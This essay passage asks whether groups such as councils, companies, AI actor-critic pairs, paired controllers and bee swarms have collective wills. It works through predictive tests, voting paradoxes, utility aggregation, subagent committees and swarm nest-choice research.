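Turchin's definition forced him to accept a salt crystal as a metasystem. This test has the advantage of excluding the crystal, if its atoms always respond to forces in the same way. Proposition 16 is less useful for ruling out collective agency among people or AI systems, since they usually adjust to one another. When they do, the proposition doesn't apply, and whether they form a collective agent remains open.

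### An actor and a critic

The paper's clearest example of a collective agent is a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is to predict reward accurately, so it tries to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, so neither part has the goal of getting the reward itself.

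Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two states of the world, red and blue. A leads to the blue state 20 per cent of the time, and B leads to it 70 per cent of the time. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in the red state and 0.9 in the blue one. An accurate critic will predict

A: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

B: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

and the actor will choose B. Now swap the rewards, so that red pays 0.9 and blue pays 0.1. The critic's predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. The pair chooses the action with the higher expected reward both times, and the same calculation works for any other probabilities.

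Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of an actor and critic together. Kenton and colleagues had earlier suggested such a model without explaining why it should be correct. An established method for reading incentives off a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the whole system plainly behaves as if it has one. The single-agent model resolves this by assigning the incentive to the pair.

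This is a good example of a group with a goal that neither member has. It is a weaker example of a group with a will, because a programmer usually decides what counts as a reward and so sets the system's goal, as a thermostat's owner does. A predictive test can identify a group's goal, but it can't show whether someone outside the group chose it.

### Five countries vote on pollution

The authors also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, to see how far each country behaved like one agent under different voting rules. Each citizen's utility depended on the country's own pollution q and on the world total Q:

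U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Citizens benefit from some pollution because it comes with production, but the benefit shrinks as q rises. The total pollution harms everyone. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The experimenters intervened by reducing a, as a tax or a campaign might, and they reduced it more for some citizens than for others.

In the high-level model there are only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country does best where a small change in q no longer helps it, which gives A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0, or

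q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The experimenters estimated D/B for each country and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in A/B. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on another 500. Their baseline forecast always predicted the level of pollution without the interventions.

They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting in their interest, and the country picks the level of pollution that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the middle vote. Under random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and does what that person wants. The errors below are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

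| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

By this measure, collective agency comes in degrees. Countries that use VCG or median voting behave much like single agents, unlike countries that draw lots. That seems right, because a country whose ruler changes with every draw has no goal that lasts from one decision to the next.

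The numbers are a less reliable measure of the degree, though. For VCG, the one-agent model is exactly right, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form. The remaining error of 0.062 must therefore come from estimation and training, and some of the error for median voting may too.

A more serious problem is that the neural network had the preferences of all 1,000 citizens as input when it set each country's A/B, which makes the test very easy to pass. Whatever pollution levels the votes produce, five rational countries would choose exactly those levels if each country's A/B were set to 2(q + (D/B)Q). A good enough network could therefore fit any voting rule whose results depend only on the citizens' preferences, however strange the rule. Random dictator is an exception because its results also depend on a lottery.

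A stricter test would let the network set a country's A/B using only that country's own citizens, and then check whether the country responded to the others as a rational agent would. VCG would still pass. The result for median voting might also hold, but the simulation doesn't show whether it would. The paper offers the example as a proof of concept, and it shows how someone could measure degrees of collective agency.

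### What prediction leaves out

Now suppose that each country has one citizen who rules it permanently. The one-agent model would fit perfectly, because the ruler's utility already has the right form. Such a country is as much an agent by the predictive test as one that uses VCG, although Rousseau would have seen only a master's private will.

The translation between the two models can be used to distinguish VCG from a permanent ruler. Under VCG, a change in any citizen's preferences changes the country's goal a little, whereas under a permanent ruler only the ruler's preferences matter. One can therefore test whether a will is collective by checking whose preferences it depends on. But this test requires looking inside the group, as well as asking whether the one-agent model predicts well.

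Strohmaier argued that the predictive view fails because it ignores what happens inside a group. His cases involve different groups that always have exactly the same members, so their behaviour overlaps. The members know what each group intends because they took part in the decisions, but an interpreter who sees only outward behaviour may not be able to tell.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a similar pair of groups, in an argument against the idea that a group believes whatever most of its members openly believe. A company has a dress code committee and a telephone committee with the same members. Every member thinks that spandex trousers are wrong for the office and knows that the others think so. Still, only the dress code committee seems to have a view on the matter.

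Defenders could reply that the two committees would behave differently if the manager asked each for a ruling on trousers. This reply works if and only if the difference between two groups' decisions would show outside the groups in some possible circumstances.

It is also unclear what counts as a group's outward behaviour. A person's skull provides a rough boundary between inside and outside, but a group has no skull. Strohmaier suggested that a member's behaviour is part of the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something external to the group. A library team acts outwardly when it puts books back on the shelves, but not when its members discuss where the books should go. An interpreter who also used those discussions would hardly differ from someone studying the group's inner workings.

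*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) takes the opposite approach and bases group agency on a group's "social fabric", which it represents as a network of ties between members. On this account, a group needs a collective goal but doesn't have to be aware of it. Ties may well explain why a group stays predictable when circumstances change, but a close-knit family can still be very bad at pursuing any goal together.

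Defenders of the predictive view can treat a group's success across many situations as indirect evidence about its internal workings. Dennett argued that complicated behaviour severely limits what could produce it. His example was a thermostat that gradually acquires eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel. The more it can do, the more complex it has to be inside, and the harder it becomes to use the same device for anything else. Similarly, a company that responds sensibly to strikes, lawsuits and new competitors must have some way of gathering information and acting on it, though its responses don't show whether a board, a founder or a computer program does this.

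### When members vote tactically

Even a well-organised group may be hard to predict as one agent if its members don't say what they think. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that when a group votes on connected questions, its members often have a reason to misreport their views on the questions they care less about to get their way on the one that matters to them.

Pettit's three workers could easily do this. The first worker thinks the danger is serious but wants to keep the pay rise, and he will lose it if he votes honestly on each premise. If he votes that the danger isn't serious, he and the second worker form a majority, and the workers keep the pay rise. The company's official view is then that there is no serious danger, although two of its three workers think there is. Someone who treated the company as a rational agent would expect it to respond to evidence of danger, but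 more evidence won't change the first worker's vote, since he already believes the danger is serious.

Moen concludes that treating such groups as agents doesn't help us explain or predict what they do. This is a strong point against people who think that most organised groups are agents, but not against the predictive test, on which these groups would score low. But tactical voting may follow a pattern. If the workers always protect their pay, an observer could predict the company quite well by treating it as an agent that wants to protect pay and doesn't much care about safety.

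### Who chooses the variables

A more basic difficulty is that the result depends on which variables and interventions a modeller includes. The one-agent model of the actor and critic covers changes to the actions, the state of the world and the rewards, but not to the critic. If someone tampers with the critic so that it always overrates A, the actor will choose A even when B would bring a higher reward. The one-agent model is then wrong, but this doesn't count against it, because the translation doesn't cover changes to the critic.

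Two models of the same behavior can differ in whether Proposition 16 applies. Suppose each scout bee in a swarm dances longer for a better nest site. If the model treats a site's quality as something the scouts observe, their rule for dancing never changes, and the proposition can show that the swarm is not an agent. If the model treats quality as part of the mechanism that determines how well each site turns out, the scouts change their dancing when the mechanism changes, and the proposition no longer applies.

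Jørgensen and colleagues accept some of this. They put very few restrictions on how interventions translate, and hold that any others have to come from the context. Dennett similarly allowed that people with different interests may ascribe different beliefs to the same person, but he answered that once we have chosen a scheme, how well it works is not up to us. That answer is fair if we want to forecast a country's pollution, but less satisfying if we want to know whether the country really has a will.

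Their models also describe equilibria, in which every agent's policy is a suitable response to the others' policies. AI systems that learn together may never reach an equilibrium, and can instead cycle through policies as each adapts to what the others have just done.

### Several agents at once

The predictive view also doesn't limit how many agents there can be in one system. The actor, the critic and the pair are all agents, each with a different goal. A company, its sales department and a saleswoman could likewise all pass the test at once. Kulveit's project depends on this overlap. Dennett argued that one real pattern in behaviour doesn't exclude another. He was discussing rival interpretations of a single person, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a company and its staff.

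A collection of agents doesn't always count as a further agent. A reader of Kulveit's post proposed a small model in which a decision shows intent only if it is the single best choice for some combination of beliefs and goals. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both decide to flip. Each player's decision can show intent, since a player might flip because they believe the other would guess any definite choice. But the pair's decision shows no intent, because no goal for the pair could make two coin flips its single best choice. The flips are equally likely to produce each of the four possible results, so their value is the average of the four, and choosing the best of those results directly would be at least as good.

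Overlapping agents make it harder to find the boundary between a system and a metasystem. If the saleswoman, her department and the company all predictably pursue goals, the predictive test alone doesn't show which of them sets the others' goals. Jørgensen and colleagues' high-level models usually leave out the members, which makes the models simple but makes it hard to express a company's wish that its staff were more loyal. To express that wish, a model would have to include both levels and show how each affects the other.

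## The sceptical view: many wills do not add up to one

Sceptics think the saleswoman and her colleagues are agents, but her department and company are not. To say that the department or the company wants something is just a way of talking about the people in it. Some sceptics think a group's will would be redundant, because the members' wills already explain everything the group does. Others think it would often be incoherent, because members with sensible preferences can form a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

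### Allport against the group mind

In *The Group Mind*, the psychologist William McDougall (1920) gave a fairly cautious account of the collective mind. He placed it in an organised set of relationships between people, which exists only in mental terms, rather than in a collective consciousness. One of his examples was a university, which is more than its buildings and present staff, and whose traditions continue whoever works there.

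In *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science*, another psychologist, Floyd Allport, answered that the traditions depend on some individuals, even if not on particular ones. They exist in the attitudes of separate people and can affect things only through those people. Allport's "group fallacy" was the mistake of explaining events by the group as a whole instead of by its members. He accepted saying that an army captured a city, since everyone knows that soldiers did it, but objected to saying that a crowd became intolerant, because readers may think this explains what the crowd did.

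Allport challenged believers in crowd minds to explain why crowds differ. If crowds are emotional and irrational by nature, why does one whip farmers who don't go to church, another loot grocery shops and another lynch Black people? Something that all crowds share can't explain the difference. A group mind can't explain its own changes either. The United States had recently adopted Prohibition, and he thought that anyone who wanted to know why would have to study how individuals responded to new conditions and to reformers.

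Allport's objection seriously weakens theories of crowd minds, which explain almost nothing about how such a mind works. It weakens List and Pettit's theory much less, because that theory predicts that three judges whose opinions stay the same will reach different verdicts under different procedures. Allport could reply that the procedure also exists only in the judges' heads. He would be right, but a collective will requires only weak emergence, so it doesn't have to exist anywhere else. The sociologist Emory Bogardus, in *Discussion of F. H. Allport's "The Group Fallacy and Social Science"*, added that there is an "individual" fallacy too, because people are as much products of their groups as independent individuals.

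### Who acts when "we" act

Kirk Ludwig's scepticism starts from the grammar of sentences about groups. Suppose Ann and Ben say, "We moved a piano." They could mean that each of them has moved a piano at some time. More likely, they mean that there was one moving of a piano and that each of them, and nobody else, was an agent of it. Neither reading includes the pair as a third agent. Ludwig treats their shared intention similarly, as what each of them intends about a plan they will carry out together.

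He extends the analysis to institutions. "The company signed the lease" can be true even if the company has no mind of its own, because a director signed it and the people involved accept a rule that her signature counts as the company's.

This account convincingly explains who performs a group's actions, but it leaves open what settles the group's goals. Ludwig could say that there were only three agents in Pettit's example of the three workers. But the decision that none of them wanted came partly from their voting procedure, which a list of the agents doesn't include.

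### Whether a group's will could cause anything

A more general argument for redundancy comes from the philosophy of mind. Jaegwon Kim used it to ask what mental states could cause if brain states already cause all our movements. Suppose a council votes five to two to close an unsafe bridge, a clerk writes to a contractor, and workers put up barriers. These people's acts are enough to close the bridge. An event that already has a sufficient cause doesn't normally have another one as well, except in coincidences such as two bullets hitting a target at the same moment. So either the council's will is the same thing as the members' acts, in which case it isn't an additional will, or it is something else and has nothing left to cause.

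The argument may also rule out individual wills, which few sceptics about groups want to give up. A councillor's nerve cells were enough to raise her arm, so by the same reasoning her intention did nothing either.

It also assumes that the most detailed cause is always the right one. When we ask why something happened, we often want to know what made the difference. If one of the five councillors in favour had been ill, the motion would still have passed by four to two. If she had swapped votes with an opponent, it would still have passed by five to two. The exact pattern of votes therefore made no difference to the bridge, but the council's decision did, because the bridge would have stayed open if the council had decided otherwise. Allport conceded much the same about the university when he allowed that its traditions could outlast any particular person.

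Sometimes facts about the members explain a decision better than facts about the group. Suppose a council votes four to three to close a bridge, and one of the four took a bribe from the owner of a ferry. Saying only that the council wanted the bridge closed leaves out the bribe that decided the vote. We can identify such cases by asking whether the outcome would have been the same with other people in the same roles. However, an explanation that holds whoever fills the roles doesn't have to involve a will. For example, a traffic jam would delay us just as long with different drivers, but it has no will.

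### Majorities that go in circles

The incoherence argument allows that groups might do things, but denies that they have consistent preferences to act on. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet discovered the basic problem in 1785. Suppose three village councillors have a grant for one project and rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
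| First councillor | Allotments | Bandstand | Car park |
| Second councillor | Bandstand | Car park | Allotments |
| Third councillor | Car park | Allotments | Bandstand |

The first and third councillors prefer the allotments to the bandstand, the first and second prefer the bandstand to the car park, and the second and third prefer the car park to the allotments. Whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would prefer another option.

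A chair who knows these rankings can get any result. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project that enters last always wins. To get the car park, for example, the chair starts with the allotments against the bandstand. The allotments win and then lose to the car park.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

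- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings the members have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

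With three or more options and a finite number of members, no procedure meets all five. With two options, majority voting does.

Independence is the condition people most often suggest dropping. The Borda count does without it. With six options, each voter gives five points to their favourite, four to the next and so on down to zero, and the highest total wins. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) discusses an example from the political theorist Gerry Mackie, in which nine people must agree on one drink for a reception. Five are from a business school and rank beer first and coffee second. The other four are either lawyers, who rank coffee first and beer second, or teetotal theologians, who rank coffee first and beer last. Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, which the business school ranks just below beer and the theologians rank below everything else.

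| Who votes, and on what | Points for beer | Points for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Business school and lawyers, six drinks | 41 | 40 |
| Business school and theologians, six drinks | 25 | 40 |
| Business school and theologians, ten drinks | 61 | 56 |
| The same, but the theologians pretend to like beer least | 45 | 56 |

In every row, five people prefer beer to coffee and four prefer coffee to beer. The winner still changes three times because the count also depends on how people rank drinks that won't be served. A caterer who wants beer to win can add drinks to the menu, and the theologians can make coffee win again by lying about their preferences.

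### Riker's conclusion and the replies

The political scientist William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that elections don't reveal a will of the people. Different procedures can produce different results from the same preferences, and no neutral test shows which result is correct. Even if people agreed on a procedure, they couldn't be sure that nobody had manipulated the agenda or voted tactically. Riker considered election results "arbitrary", by which, Dowding explains, he meant that they can't reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences, not that they are random. He argued that the idea that governments should carry out the people's will fails because it is "empty", not because it is "morally wrong", in a passage quoted in Ingham's *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013).

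Riker still supported democracy because voters can remove bad rulers. Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, objects that this defence fails too, because if election results are arbitrary, politicians may wonder why they should govern well. Dowding replies on Riker's behalf that voters only have to be more likely to remove bad politicians than good ones.

Mackie's more important reply is historical. Riker had supported his theory with stories of politicians who exploited cycles. In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie disputes Riker's accounts of American politics before the Civil War. In *Democracy Defended*, he examines the dozen or so cases of agenda manipulation that Riker and his followers had reported, and argues that in each case either the manipulation didn't happen or the evidence for it was very weak. He also points out that Riker had to know what voters really preferred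 to show that somebody had manipulated a vote, even though he said we can't learn this from votes.

Records of actual ballots support Mackie. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a way to count ranked votes, looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. It found one in 536 of 538 American elections with ranked ballots and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only about 74 per cent of 22,309 online polls had one, though some of the rest may have had ties instead of cycles.

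*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model with random preferences and at least three voters, a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. Real voters' rankings seem to be much more orderly, and cycles are far less common among them.

This weakens Riker's case without refuting all of it. Even when there is a clear majority preference, a procedure can miss it. *BallotRank* also discusses two American elections in which instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers their votes, elected someone other than the Condorcet winner. Dowding thinks that Mackie's history is excellent but that Mackie never shows why any one procedure expresses the general will better than the others.

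Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, try to reconcile Arrow's theorem with the hope that people can reach meaningful decisions by talking. It can be enough for discussion to help people agree on what their disagreement is about, even if they don't resolve it.

Suppose the village councillors come to see the projects as points on a line from quiet to traffic, with the allotments at one end, the bandstand in the middle and the car park at the other end. Someone who ranks the projects only by their distance from a preferred point on this line will never put the bandstand last. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In the original table, each project is somebody's last choice, so no line could fit all three rankings. But if the third councillor swaps the allotments and the bandstand in their ranking, the bandstand beats each of the other projects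 by two votes to one, even though the three councillors still have different favourites.

List and three colleagues tested this idea with Deliberative Polls. In these polls, 130 to 350 randomly chosen people receive balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend in discussion, and answer the same questions before and afterwards (List 2017, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*). *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* reports that preferences moved closer to being single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to deliberate more effectively. Agreement about the options themselves didn't generally increase.

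That is good evidence that groups can reduce the problem by talking, at least in well-organised discussions. The winner will be the favourite of whoever is in the middle of the line, but that doesn't mean this person is in charge, because who is in the middle depends on where everyone else stands.

### Adding up utilities

Arrow's procedures can use only rankings, so they can't take account of how much anyone cares. The economist John Harsanyi allowed more information. Suppose a councillor is indifferent between getting the bandstand for certain and taking a 70 per cent chance of the allotments and a 30 per cent chance of the car park. We can then give each option a number, called its utility for her, with the bandstand's seven-tenths of the way from the car park's to the allotments'.

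Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each member, and the group, ranks gambles by their expected utility. It also assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities, and that whenever the members all prefer one gamble to another, or are all indifferent, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

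U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The weights stay fixed, but the theorem doesn't determine what they should be. It even allows a group to give one member a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which would make that member a dictator.

The AI researchers Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a similar result for an agent, such as a corporation or a shared robot, that acts for several people. They require its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The weights come from a graph on which each policy is a point, with one person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and another's on the vertical axis. The agent can also choose between policies by lottery, which fills in any dents in the shape the points make. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape. A straight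 line can touch the edge there without crossing into the shape, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

Fixed weights stop working when people disagree about the facts. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights produce this better deal. A robot that weights them equally always halves the cake, and one that strongly favours Alice gives it all to her whatever its colour.

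Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to adjust the weights as it learns. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to whatever the agent then observed. Suppose two business partners start with equal weights and gave a wet spring probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the spring is wet, the weights change as follows:

| | First partner | Second partner |
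|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to a wet spring | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Weight after, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After a dry spring the weights would be 0.125 and 0.875 instead. By their own estimates, each partner expects an average weight of about 0.69, so both would agree to this arrangement. It works like a bet on the weather in which the stake is influence over the business.

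The partnership can still be understood as a single agent, though an odd one. It acts as if it were unsure whether the first partner's beliefs are true and it has the first partner's goals, or the second partner's beliefs are true and it has the second partner's goals. But the weather shifts the balance between the partners' goals, even if neither partner's goals change. The partner who loses the bet also has a reason to back out, so the arrangement lasts only if both remain willing to honour it, or something forces them to.

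### A committee of vetoes

A group with circular preferences can lose money by acting on them. Suppose the village council has chosen the allotments and can change its mind for a small fee. One majority would pay to switch to the car park, another to switch from there to the bandstand, and a third to go back to the allotments. The council would be back where it started after paying three fees. People often conclude that an agent nobody can exploit like this must have a single utility function, which gives every option a value.

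John Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that this is a mistake. Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so each vetoes a switch from their preferred pizza to the other's. The committee never returns to a pizza it has given up, because every change it accepts is better for at least one member and worse for none. But it has no settled preference between the pepperoni and mushroom pizzas, and keeps whichever it already has.

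Wentworth also argued that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options match those of some committee of this kind. His main real-world example was a financial market, where traders accept only trades that don't make them worse off. Earlier trades determine who is rich, which affects what the market as a whole buys next, so the market can behave differently at the same prices.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had found a similar arrangement while studying Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he kept Arrow's other conditions but no longer required indifference to be transitive, so a group could be indifferent between A and B and between B and C without being indifferent between A and C. Relaxing this requirement adds only "liberum veto" oligarchies, in which the group prefers one option to another if all the oligarchs do, and never if any oligarch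 strictly prefers the reverse. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, and in Wentworth's committee every member is an oligarch.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell (2023) imagined that the two of them had to share a pizza, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better than either. We can't treat the missing preferences as ties, because if anchovy were exactly as good as each of the other two, pepperoni and mushroom would be equally good, and both men prefer pepperoni.

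The vetoes can keep John and David from swapping mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes, so that they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. If offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, this would be a bad deal for David. They can make it fair by letting chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom, and nothing else changes. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility.

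Wentworth and Lorell concluded that members with vetoes have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group acts as if it had a single utility function. They also listed several ways the argument could fail. The members might not agree on a contract, or they might later learn something that makes them regret it. They might also expect different offers, and then no single set of probabilities may suit them all. Bets might solve this problem, as they do for Alice and Bob.

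Most economists think that real markets have no "representative agent", a single imaginary trader whose preferences sum up everybody's. Wentworth and Lorell ask why, if so, nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts for a share of the gains. Perhaps finding the right people and making them keep their promises often costs more than the contracts are worth. They identify a reason for groups to become more unified, but they don't show how far most groups will get.

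### Wills with gaps and wills with cycles

A group can have a will even if its preferences are incomplete. The committee with the anchovy problem firmly prefers pepperoni to mushroom and will act on that, though it has no preference about anchovy. Similarly, a person may want to be either a lawyer or a musician and be unable to say which is better, but still have a will. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue that decision theory should allow for them.

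Cycles are a more serious problem. If the village council can reopen its decision every month, its three majorities will keep overturning one another and never settle how to use the grant. The council then has no will on the matter, although all three councillors do. If it fixes the order of voting in advance and doesn't reopen the question, it will choose a project and build it, which is enough for a steering will. Riker would say that the result is an artefact of the procedure, and he would be partly right, because the result depends on both the councillors and their rules, and no collective preference existed before the vote. But a will that comes partly from a procedure can still be the group's own, as long as nobody chose the procedure to get a particular result.

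It is harder to argue that the council has a reasoned will. Suppose it builds the car park, and a villager asks why it didn't build the bandstand, which two of the three councillors preferred to the car park. The council can explain how it voted, but it can't give its reason for preferring the car park, because it had no such reason.

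## Whether a collective will needs a controller

Any will the village council has comes from three councillors and a voting rule, with nobody above them. That is awkward for the cybernetic view, which looks for a controller. Some groups also lack a chair and an agenda, yet they maintain one result despite disturbances. They may have wills of their own, or they may just be stable, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl.

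### Two controllers and one variable

William Powers's perceptual control theory holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to a value they want, called the reference value. A driver on a windy road, for example, turns the wheel whenever the car drifts from where she wants it in the lane, rather than planning each turn. In 1993 the sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated what happens when two such controllers act on the same variable but have different reference values for it, a result Taylor (2023) describes in *Powers of Perceptual Control*.

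Let x be the variable. Each controller pushes on it with a force g(r − x), where r is its reference value and g, its gain, is how hard it pushes for each unit of error. A disturbance d pushes on it too. If x is the sum of all the pushes, then

x = d + Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − x)

and collecting the terms in x gives

x = (d + Σ gᵢrᵢ) / (1 + Σ gᵢ)

Suppose the first controller has a gain of 100 and a target of 10 for x, while the second has a gain of 300 and a target of 20. With no disturbance, x settles at 7,000/401, or about 17.46. A disturbance of 40 would move x by 40 without the controllers, but with them it moves x only to 7,040/401, or about 17.56.

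A single controller with a gain of 400 and a reference value of 17.5 would produce exactly the same numbers. Taylor calls this apparent controller a "Giant Virtual Controller". An experimenter who could only push on the variable and observe the result could not tell it from a real one. By a purely predictive test, then, the pair has a goal of 17.5, although neither member has that goal.

The difference shows up in how hard the two controllers work when nothing disturbs x:

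| | First controller's push | Second controller's push |
|---|---|---|
| They want 10 and 20 | −746 | +763 |
| They both want 17.5 | +4 | +13 |

In the first row, each controller uses nearly all its effort to cancel the other's. Better controllers make this worse, because doubling both gains roughly doubles both pushes while x hardly moves. Powers wrote in his 1973 book that the higher the quality of the control systems, the "more violent and disabling" the result of a conflict between them (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2013).

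The arrangement may not last, either. In McClelland's demonstration, each controller kept pushing harder as long as any error remained. In such a conflict, the forces grow until one controller reaches its limit, and the other then controls the variable as if the first weren't there. The stronger member's private goal then replaces the joint goal.

A group can stabilize a quantity that no member perceives. Suppose two people share an office and a lamp, and each turns the lamp up or down to keep the light at her own desk steady. If x is daylight and y is lamplight, one desk gets x + y and the other, nearer the window, gets 1.2x + 0.8y. If both people respond equally strongly, the average of the light at the two desks, 1.1x + 0.9y, stays nearly constant as clouds pass, though neither person perceives that average.

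Taylor distinguishes collective control from side effects that add up. Global warming is such a side effect, because presumably nobody is trying to make the Earth warmer, but everything people do takes energy, much of it from fossil fuels. The same distinction applies to a computer demonstration described by IAPCT, an association for perceptual control theory. Each agent tries to get close to a target and to stay a certain distance from other agents. Different settings produce patterns that range from ducklings following a parent to a large crowd, although each agent controls only its own distances.

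McClelland's pair actively controls something, unlike a hydrogen molecule or a salt crystal. But neither member is aiming for 17.5, the value where x has settled. One keeps acting to bring x down to 10 and the other to bring it up to 20, and neither changes its goal in response to that value. If a will is what determines which goal an agent's actions serve, the pair still has two conflicting wills.

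### How a swarm picks a nest

Honeybees looking for a nest site also disagree at first, but they eventually settle on one site. Several hundred of the oldest bees in a swarm act as scouts. When one of them dances for a site, others inspect it and may dance for it too. Better sites get more dancing, so their support tends to grow faster. Once the number of scouts at one site reaches a threshold, which biologists call a quorum, scouts start making a piping sound that prepares the rest of the swarm to fly there.

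*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2012) reports that scouts also discourage one another from dancing. A scout butts her head against a dancer and gives a vibrating signal about a fifth of a second long. One signal usually has no immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop. Of 40 dancers that the researchers filmed closely, 23 received signals, and those 23 stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal.

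To find out who was silencing whom, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting holes and offered each two identical boxes. They marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other. While a swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After the piping began, the numbers were 185 and 210, about as expected if scouts signalled to any dancer they met. Seeley and colleagues think this later, general silencing helps ensure that all the scouts are with the swarm when it leaves.

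Two more swarms had only one box. During the choice, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms with two boxes. This is good evidence that the early signals mainly reflect competition between sites, though it comes from only four swarms.

The researchers then modelled the effect of the signals mathematically. If scouts only convert each other from one site to the other, or signal to everyone alike, a choice between two equally good sites ends in permanent deadlock. If they signal often enough, and mainly to supporters of the other site, one site wins at random. When one site is sufficiently better, the swarm should settle on it.

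A simple version of the model shows why the target matters. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and u the share committed to neither. Uncommitted scouts find each site equally often by themselves. Supporters also recruit them at a rate ρ, and lose interest at a rate α. The lead of the first site over the second then changes as follows:

d(a − b)/dt = (a − b)(ρu − α)

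The lead grows only if ρu is greater than α, so enough scouts must remain uncommitted. Without stop signals, the two camps recruit too many of them and any lead disappears. Signals sent to the other camp remove the same number of supporters from each camp, because the larger camp sends more signals but has fewer rivals to receive them. These signals return scouts to the uncommitted pool without directly reducing the lead, and the larger camp then recruits more of those scouts. If scouts signalled to everyone, the larger camp would lose more supporters than the smaller one, and the deadlock would return.

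Seeley and colleagues compare the swarm's decision process with a model of how primate brains make decisions. In that model, groups of neurons build up evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group passes a threshold. No neuron compares the options, but people don't usually conclude that the monkey hasn't chosen. We have equally little reason to deny that the swarm has chosen just because no scout chooses for it. However, the comparison only covers how a choice is made, and a monkey has many other goals that its choice has to fit with.

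The signallers may not know what the group is responding to. *Hive Minded*, a study of foraging honeybees, reports that the bees that gave stop signals probably did not themselves know that the quality of the food had changed.

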